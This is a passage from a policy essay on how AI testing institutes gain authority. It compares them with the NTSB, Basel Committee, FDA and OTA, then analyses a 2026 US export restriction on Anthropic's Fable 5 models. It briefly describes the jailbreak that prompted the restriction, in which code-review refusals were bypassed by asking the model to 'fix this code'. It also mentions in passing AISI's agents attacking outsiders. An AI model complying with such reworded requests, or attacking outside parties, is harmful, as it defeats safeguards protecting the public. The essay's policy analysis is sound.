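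The board has had far less success with ADS-B In, a device that receives the positions broadcast by other aircraft. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but it does not require ADS-B In, which the board called for in 2008. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, the board's chair, Homendy (2026), told senators that ADS-B In would have warned the helicopter's crew, who got no warning, 48 seconds before the collision. The airliner's crew would have had 59 seconds of warning instead of 19.5.

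Even this did not settle the matter quickly. A senior FAA official supported an ADS-B In requirement in August 2025 (Broderick (2025), in *FAA Fully Backs ADS-B In Mandate, Senior Official Assures NTSB*). Thirteen months later the agency still had not told the board whether it would write one, and the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses on the collision unacceptable (Ryan (2026), in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*). The FAA's head said he could act without Congress but would prefer its direction (Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

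Opponents in the House of Representatives objected to the cost, and Sam Graves, who chairs its transportation committee, called the technology "emerging" and doubted that airlines could fit it to 5,500 airliners, according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*. Homendy replied that a receiver for a small plane costs a few hundred dollars and that American Airlines had already equipped more than 300 jets. On 17 November 2026, Graves and other committee leaders from both chambers agreed in principle on a requirement, though they had not settled the rules for military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). If Congress enacts the requirement, it will have taken 18 years and followed a disaster.

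Railways took even longer. Positive train control stops a train automatically if it is speeding or has missed a signal. For more than 50 years, the board urged railways to install it, and it investigated 154 accidents that the system would have prevented, according to NTSB (2021). Those accidents killed 305 people, Trains reported. After a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required the system in 2008 but twice extended the deadline, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020 (Omaha Daily Record's *Major Railroad Safety Technology Installed By Deadline*). By contrast, the Transportation Secretary acted at once when the board urgently recommended keeping helicopters away from aircraft using one of the Washington airport's runways, a change much cheaper than re-equipping an industry.

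AI testers are worse off than the board in most ways that matter here. The board investigates accidents that have already happened, so nobody disputes that something went wrong, whereas a tester usually reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The board's investigators can also subpoena what they need. If they persuade the FAA, it can bind every airline, but an AISI that persuades a minister has no such regulator to act on its findings. A recommendation that takes 18 years to succeed would also come too late for a model that its developer will replace within a year.

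The legal limits on using the board's reports would transfer easily to AI evaluation. Courts may not use the reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to help investigators, but the FAA may still base regulations on the reports. The House bills on CAISI would instead stop regulators from using what companies share.

### The bankers at Basel

In 1974 the German bank Herstatt failed in the middle of its currency trades and left banks in other countries unpaid. The central bank governors of the leading economies then set up the Basel Committee so that bank supervisors could work together. Under its *Charter*, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus. Its members promise to put its standards into their own law by an agreed date and to let the committee review whether they have.

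Its best-known standard concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer. In 1988, the first accord set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Ordinary company loans counted in full, so a bank that lent €100 million to companies needed €8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half, so the same amount of mortgage lending needed €4 million. More than 100 countries eventually adopted this rule, though most of them had no part in writing it.

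The Basel Committee had little need for power of its own, largely because its members already had it. They are central banks and bank supervisors, and the committee had 45 of them from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, KNF. The officials who agree on a standard in Basel can often impose it on banks at home, or advise the ministry that will. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes how the committee encouraged members to use whatever powers they had to enact its guidelines.

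Markets added to the pressure. In January 1987 the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced a joint capital standard. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein, who wrote about the negotiations in 1989, saw this as the step that persuaded other countries to join. Foreign banks might have had to meet the Anglo-American standard to work in New York or London, so their governments, especially Japan's, were better off negotiating a common one. After 1988, lenders and credit-rating agencies could compare any bank with the Basel minimum, and a bank below it could expect to pay more to borrow. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also began to assess countries against the committee's principles for supervision. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. Some small countries may have copied the rule because they lacked the staff to design one, as in an information cascade.

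Members still break their promises when they find a standard burdensome enough. In 2014 the committee's reviewers graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with Basel III, the accord that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and the EU kept several of the exceptions they had objected to. The last part of Basel III was due in January 2023, and the EU, Britain and the United States all missed the date.

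Wide adoption is also weak evidence that a standard measures the right thing. In the summer of 2007 the British bank Northern Rock comfortably met its capital requirement and raised its dividend. That September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing that suddenly became unavailable, a risk the capital ratio did not measure.

The obvious counterpart in AI is the international network of evaluation institutes. Its members have scientists but mostly lack the power to compel developers, with the EU AI Office the main exception. When the Bank of England agreed to a capital rule, it could make British banks follow it, but when AISI agrees to a testing method in San Diego, developers are free to ignore it. Market pressure is weaker too. A bank's lenders care about its capital because they lose money if it fails, whereas a chatbot's customers have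 little to lose from its knowledge of biological weapons. In 1987 Britain could also threaten to exclude foreign banks because they needed to do business in London, but it is much less clear that American AI companies need to do business in Britain.

### Thalidomide and the reputation of the FDA

The FDA's history fits the idea that reputation can come before power, although the agency already had a legal role in drug approval when it became famous. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Companies did not have to show that the drug worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

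In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency only weeks before. She thought the evidence of safety was thin and told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did this repeatedly as the company resubmitted and its representatives complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read in a British medical journal that patients who had taken the drug for a long time had nerve damage, and she asked what the drug might do in pregnancy. In November German doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application the following March.

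Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had few cases, mostly because Kelsey kept the drug off the market, though the company had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors under the loose rules for trials. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told her story on its front page. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a drug bill largely about prices. By October Congress had passed a version centred on safety and proof. From then on, a company needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug and had to show in well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

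The political scientist Daniel Carpenter tells this history in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He defines an organisation's reputation as what its audiences believe about its distinctive abilities, roles and obligations. They may judge an agency by its results, morals, technical skill or respect for procedure, and it can do well on one and badly on another. The FDA's audiences included drug companies, doctors, scientists and members of Congress, and something that impressed pharmacologists could infuriate a company.

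Carpenter traces three kinds of power to that reputation. The first is the ability to give orders. The second is control of a gate that companies have to pass through repeatedly, which gives them a reason not to offend the gatekeeper. The third is the ability to shape how other people think, such as what they count as a proper drug trial. An evaluation body without a statute can still have some of this third kind of power. For example, when researchers abroad test models with AISI's Inspect software, AISI influences what they regard as a normal test.

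He also argues that Kelsey's decision was less of an accident than the newspapers suggested. During the 1940s and 1950s, the FDA had hired pharmacologists and begun to ask whether drugs worked, reasoning that a useless drug for a serious illness is not safe. He says the 1962 law codified and greatly strengthened much of what the agency had already begun to do.

The children's injuries from thalidomide made some law likely whatever the FDA had done. Congress had legislated after the deaths of 1937, when the agency had no comparable success to show, and other countries tightened their drug laws after thalidomide even though their authorities had allowed the drug. But I think the injuries only partly explain what Congress chose. The FDA's standing helps explain why Congress trusted that agency with so much discretion.

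Britain's response to thalidomide is a closer precedent for AISI than anything in the American story. In 1963 ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs with no statutory powers. The industry's trade associations promised that their members would not sell a new drug against its advice, and the arrangement worked well enough to last until a licensing system replaced it under the Medicines Act of 1968. The companies had just seen the damage a bad drug could do to their industry, and they knew legislation was likely. AI developers have made no such collective promise to AISI.

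Kelsey's doubts also stopped the sale, because the company had to wait while its application was incomplete. AI testers lack that power, and a developer can launch on the planned date even if AISI has doubts. Americans could also see what Kelsey had spared them, because other countries had sold the drug. Developers usually release a model in most countries at about the same time, so the public rarely gets such a comparison.

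### How Congress closed its own technology office

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 because members suspected that the executive branch knew far more about technology than they did. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The OTA informed committees but could not compel anyone to follow its advice. Over 23 years it produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, drawing on experts from industry, universities and campaign groups.

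Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment the next year. Congress never repealed the statute that created it, so the office still exists in law.

The new majority said it closed the office to save money. It had promised to cut government and wanted to start with Congress. But the office cost about $22 million a year, around 1 percent of spending on the legislative branch. Such small savings don't explain why Congress closed this office and left others open, although a small office may have made a convenient symbol.

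Some Republicans thought the office was biased. Early critics regarded it as a vehicle for Senator Edward Kennedy, its first chairman, and in the 1980s its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme angered the programme's supporters. This probably lost the office some allies, but it does not explain why the office survived six years of a Republican Senate under Reagan, or why Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led the attempt to save it.

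Others complained that it was slow. A full assessment often took more than a year, and the committee that had asked for it might have voted by then. The Congressional Research Service also employs neutral experts, but it survived the same round of cuts. It answers questions from individual members, sometimes within hours, so its work was useful to every member every week.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), gives an explanation that partly includes the others. The office served committees controlled by both parties, so it learned to be neutral and to avoid telling Congress what to do. This earned it respect but left it without a group of members who would fight for it. Its main users were senior committee leaders, and many of them lost their influence at once when the 1994 election brought in new chairs and moved power from committees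 to the party leadership. Bimber's explanation seems to me the best of the four because it accounts for why Congress cut this office in particular and why it did so then.

AI testers have some protection that the technology office lacked. The office mostly gathered and weighed what other people knew, so Congress could turn to universities or the National Academies instead. AISI produces measurements that few others can make, and CAISI had OpenAI lobbying to protect it in 2026. Nobody outside Congress had a comparable stake in the office. But CAISI shares the office's main weakness, because the people who use its advice can also take away its funding, and an election can replace them all.

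### Law, expertise and people who need the advice

| Body | Who had to respond to it | Main users | Disasters behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The Transportation Secretary, within 90 days | The FAA, manufacturers, Congress | Crashes | It survives, and costly advice waits for decades |
| Basel Committee | Its members, by promise | The same members | Bank failures | Most countries adopted its first accord |
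| FDA before 1962 | Companies applying to sell a drug | Doctors, Congress | The poisonings of 1937, then thalidomide | Congress gave it much more power |
| OTA | Nobody | Committee leaders | None | Congress ended its funding |

The success of these bodies seems to have depended more on what the law required of other people than on whether they had a statute. The Basel Committee has no statute, yet it has outlived the technology office, which had one, by three decades. A cabinet secretary had to respond to the crash investigators, and a drug company had to wait for Kelsey. The codification bill that the House science committee approved would secure CAISI's existence without requiring anyone to respond to its findings, leaving it closer to the technology office than to the NTSB.

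All four bodies had respected experts but only three lasted, so expertise alone cannot have been enough. The cases can't show whether it was necessary, because all four had it. The three that lasted also had users who met with them regularly and could not easily go elsewhere, which fits Bimber's account of the fourth.

But the table equally supports another explanation, that the three survivors dealt with disasters that frightened the public and the technology office did not. With only one failure among four cases, anything the failed body lacked and the others had will look decisive. Three yes-or-no factors, such as a duty to respond, dependable users and a disaster, can combine in eight ways, and four cases cover at most half of them.

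The choice of cases makes this worse. These bodies are well known because something memorable happened to them, and an advisory committee that ministers ignored for 20 years would not be on the list. Three of the four are American, and all four outcomes were known before anyone looked for a cause. A better test would take every advisory body that a few governments founded in the same decade, whatever became of it, and check whether those with a duty to respond or dependable users kept their influence more often than the rest.

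## How the sources compare when they conflict

In June and July 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models and then lifted the restriction. It also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. British or American government scientists had tested all three models, the Commerce Department had legal power over exports, and several of the president's advisers had strong views. These decisions are the best public evidence of which source of authority prevails in a conflict, although much of what we know about them comes from unnamed people with a stake in the story.

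### How Fable and Mythos went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cyber work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not name the American agency, but its testing agreement was with CAISI.

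Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with Amazon.

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026), security researchers also began checking Amazon's claim. It seems unknown whether any of them worked for CAISI. An unnamed senior official told the Journal that Trump approved the restriction despite doubts inside the White House about its effect on innovation.

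An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21, and users had lost Fable by about ten. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* repeats Politico's list of seven officials in the talks before the order. The list includes Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross, but nobody from CAISI.

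The letter told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Neither depends on how easily someone can jailbreak a model, so Commerce could act without asking its own testers.

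The legal case was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see a model's answers but not its weights or code, and that Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train a copy of the model on its answers, but it had previously said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

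The technical case also looks weak. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who appears to be the only outsider to have read Amazon's report, described it in a response quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. She said Fable refused to review code for security flaws but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its fixes into test scripts, partly by hand. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models, some much less capable, that could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris also thought the findings should never have triggered export controls.

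The administration's defence was mostly about Anthropic's behaviour. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic disputed parts of that account. If the official was right, the decision depended partly on whether the government trusted Anthropic, which no test of Fable could settle.

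### What CAISI's assessment changed

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. They had been offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

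By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Transformer describes a smaller role for CAISI, calling it only peripherally involved in the decisions on both companies' models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also mentions CAISI's testing, but it adds little because it apparently relies on Anthropic's post.

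Both accounts could be accurate. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong, its view counted against the June order, and officials either hadn't heard it or went ahead anyway. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the order. The assessment may later have helped Lutnick justify lifting the controls. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were also pressing Commerce to restore access, so Commerce might have done so without the assessment.

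The White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the public learned CAISI's verdict from Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI had tested. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI had reservations that Anthropic left out.

No known legal order required OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted it to a small group of partners at the government's request and said it had shared their details with the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which suggests closer control than the Straits Times account does. Altman's public complaint about "the government picking the customers" is consistent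 with McNeal's account. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but the request must have been hard to turn down because Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier.

The table sets out the three decisions. A dagger marks entries that rest at least partly on unnamed sources.

| | Restriction, 12 June | Lifting, 30 June | GPT-5.6, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | US government, AISI and private testers before launch; Amazon afterwards | Anthropic; CAISI, by Anthropic's account | OpenAI and AISI, among others |
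| Who received a briefing | Bessent, from Jassy†; CAISI's head† | Officials, from Anthropic | Officials, from OpenAI |
| Who decided | Lutnick, with Trump's approval† | Lutnick, under pressure from Bessent and Wiles† | The White House made the request, and OpenAI complied |
| Legal power | Export Control Reform Act | Export Control Reform Act | None known |
| CAISI's part | Apparently tested a model days earlier, to little effect† | Found the safeguards strong, by Anthropic's account | Peripheral† |

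Executive direction prevailed each time. A statute backed it against Anthropic, and Anthropic's example probably helped it prevail with OpenAI. CAISI's expertise may have affected how the first dispute ended, but there is no public evidence that it affected how the dispute began.

### Five questions about each source

| Source | Does it bind the unwilling? | How fast can a body gain it? | Who can withdraw it? | Does it survive a change of government? | Does it depend on access to models? |
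|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Only if it grants powers | Years | The legislature | Usually | No, and it can supply access |
| Executive direction | Only with another power behind it | Days or weeks | The leader | Only if the new leader agrees | No, and it can help win access |
| Access agreements | No | Months | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | So far, on new terms | They provide it |
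| Expertise | No | Months for staff, years for a record | Nobody directly | Yes, if the staff stay | Yes, except with open-weight models |
| Acceptance | No, but a refusal may need explaining | Years | Each user separately | If the users remain | Indirectly |

The sources differ in whether they can bind an unwilling developer. The EU AI Office can fine a developer that refuses it, but the codification bill for CAISI would not bind any developer. Trump's advisers could compel Anthropic because Commerce could invoke export law, but no such order backed their request to OpenAI. Anthropic cooperated with AISI, but that did not oblige the company to submit Mythos 5.1. AISI's expertise in finding jailbreaks did not stop OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6. Because AISI was accepted, its absence from Mythos 5.1 became a matter for Parliament, but the prime minister was the one who had to answer there.

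Some sources of authority take longer to establish than others. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force within a week of signing the White House Accord. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The American institute signed its first two access agreements nine months after its founding. AISI hired more than 30 technical researchers in about six months, but gaining acceptance took longer. Nearly two years passed between its first joint report on a new model and the public complaints about Mythos 5.1.

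The sources of authority differ in who can withdraw them and how easily. The White House could stop CAISI from publishing just by instructing it to, whereas opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment had to win a vote in Congress to defund it. Developers can withhold their models, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, possibly at the American government's request. Whatever a government orders, developers will still know that AISI's jailbreaks worked, but a government can remove the people who have the skill, as the White House did with Collin Burns at CAISI. Any user of a body's work can stop relying on it, but OpenAI kept sending models to AISI after AISI's own agents attacked outsiders.

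**A change of government.** The American institute and its first two access agreements outlasted Biden's AI order because the Trump administration wanted them, though the agreements continued on new terms. AISI kept its scientists and users when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, but this was a mild test because Labour supported it. The Office of Technology Assessment faced a harder test after the 1994 election and closed despite having a statute.

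**Access to models.** A statute can create a body without guaranteeing it any models to test, as South Korea's allows, or give it a right to them, as Europe's does. A president can assign a testing task before any developer has agreed to take part. Expertise goes out of date without new models to test, but getting them doesn't always require the developer's cooperation. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them. Acceptance depends on a body continuing to produce findings, and AISI could add nothing to its record on Mythos 5.1 without access to the model.

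The table supports some rankings, though future events could overturn them. Statutes that grant powers rank first for compulsion, ahead of executive direction. That ranking would look wrong if a developer defied the AI Office without consequence, or if developers regularly delayed launches they wanted because of AISI's findings. Executive direction ranks first for speed. Access agreements would rank above it if new institutes signed up all the main developers within days but waited months for a minister's instructions.

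Statute is the most durable source of authority, with expertise and acceptance second and executive direction last. What happened to the technology office is evidence against ranking statute far ahead of the others. If AISI kept its standing under a British government that wanted to sideline it, expertise and acceptance might rank first.

### How the sources affect one another

AISI lost its access to Fable through a decision unrelated to its work. The June order came days after the launch of Fable, which AISI's scientists had helped test. It covered every foreign national, so as written it shut them out along with Anthropic's customers. An institute's expertise therefore depends on access that another country's government can end.

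Pressure from one part of a government can also win access for another. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work with evaluators, and computing power for testing. Some of this continued its existing work with CAISI. But the government can choose which agencies become partners, and Executive Order 14409 had just put the National Security Agency (NSA) ahead of CAISI. By choosing the NSA, the White House would displace CAISI even though its backing had won more access for American testing.

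An evaluation body can get authority from acceptance only if users can see its findings. OpenAI could act on what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent because it received the details privately. But a bank deciding in July whether to use Fable had only Anthropic's short description of CAISI's view.

Commerce used its legal power to restrict exports without publishing any technical case, which made the order harder to defend. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked which evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether other public models had the same capability. With a published CAISI assessment, Commerce could have answered most of these questions, and other developers would have known what standard to expect. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export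 administration at Commerce, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's approach showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

An agreed standard could connect findings to decisions more reliably. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
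- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic is right about the eight other models. If a government had promised beforehand to act only above a certain score, Commerce would have had to show that Fable exceeded it. Companies that sell models have an interest in a lenient scale. CAISI or AISI could reasonably maintain the scale instead, since that requires expertise and some independence from developers but no power to compel them.

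### Whether reputation or law comes first

People who think legal authority follows reputation would advise a new institute to concentrate on good work. Others would tell it to seek a statute while it has political support, because they think a reputation without legal backing lasts only until someone powerful objects.

The Food and Drug Administration's history partly supports putting reputation first, since the agency gained much stronger powers after it kept thalidomide off the US market. But Europe gave the AI Office its powers before the office had a record of evaluating models. AISI has the best public record of the three bodies, yet Britain's plan for compulsory testing lapsed. Most of the American bills that would impose requirements on developers bypass CAISI, despite its good reputation. A good reputation doesn't seem to persuade legislators to strengthen a body, though it may help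 one they have already decided to strengthen.

The White House's treatment of CAISI and AISI in 2026 supports the case for securing a legal mandate first. The White House could stop CAISI from publishing and apparently delay AISI's access to models, and neither body had a legal remedy. But AISI kept its reputation even without that access, as the complaints about Mythos 5.1 showed.

A powerful opponent can therefore interrupt an unprotected body's work at once, but the body's reputation will take longer to fade. In AI it may still fade fairly quickly, because developers replace their leading models every few months. After a year without access, AISI would know most about models that few people still used.

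A statute can't fully protect access either, since American law could still forbid a company to share its model abroad.

If Parliament gave AISI a statute mainly because of its results, without a disaster to prompt it, that would be good evidence for building a reputation before seeking a legal mandate. If the United States openly opposed British testing for a year and developers still sent their models, the case for getting the legal mandate first would be much weaker.

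### Three bodies and one reluctant developer

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that may be dangerous and doesn't want outsiders to test it.

The EU AI Office could demand access to a model unless its developer stayed out of Europe, but it might struggle to test the model well. The Fable dispute did not test the Office's powers, because the Commission could not yet enforce them.

AISI could not demand access to the model, but it could offer findings the developer would value, and British ministers could ask questions in public. If the developer agreed, AISI would probably learn more than the AI Office, but if the developer still refused, AISI would learn almost nothing about that model.

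CAISI could not demand the model either, but it is part of the department that took Fable offline with a letter. The developer would find it very hard to refuse access if the White House wanted CAISI's opinion. However, CAISI might test the model well and still not affect the decision if the White House preferred to hear from someone else.

The AI Office therefore ranks first for dealing with a reluctant developer, AISI for learning about a model the developer is willing to share, and CAISI for potential influence if the president supports it. The AI Office's ranking would be in doubt if its first compulsory evaluation produced less information than AISI obtains by consent. If AISI repeatedly missed serious flaws that others found, that would count against its ranking. CAISI's ranking would be hard to defend if the president publicly backed its tests and developers still ignored them.

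### Whether testers should have more authority than officials grant

A weak mandate may be what elected officials wanted. Voters can remove a president or a government, but they never chose the scientists at AISI and CAISI. If companies and ministers treated a bad test result as a reason not to launch, the testers would have something close to a veto that no legislature had granted. A company harmed by a mistaken assessment would have no right to a hearing, although the FRONTIER Act would give it one against the Commerce Secretary. By this argument, CAISI had the right role in June, when it tested the model and the elected president made the decision.

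The argument is persuasive when applied to decisions, since testing can't settle how much risk to accept. Even Anthropic, which had just lost access to its own best models, wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and did not ask for testers to decide. If a test result is going to stop a launch, someone accountable to voters should set the threshold beforehand.

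The argument is weaker for factual beliefs, because a president's authority to decide that a jailbreak is too dangerous doesn't settle whether eight other models have the same capability. Secrecy threatens democratic control more than trusting the testers does, because voters and legislators need to see the findings to judge how the president used them.

Elected officials also disagree about how much authority to grant. While the White House kept CAISI's findings private, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two of its officials about reports of the halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Congress pays for CAISI's work, so its members have a good claim to see it even if the president doesn't want to publish it.

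Limiting the testers' authority also does not stop other unelected people from influencing elected officials. In June, Jassy had some of that influence because he could raise the matter directly with the Treasury Secretary. He may have acted responsibly, but Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Trump's reported approval gave the order democratic backing, but it is not publicly known whether he had heard CAISI's view of the safeguards.
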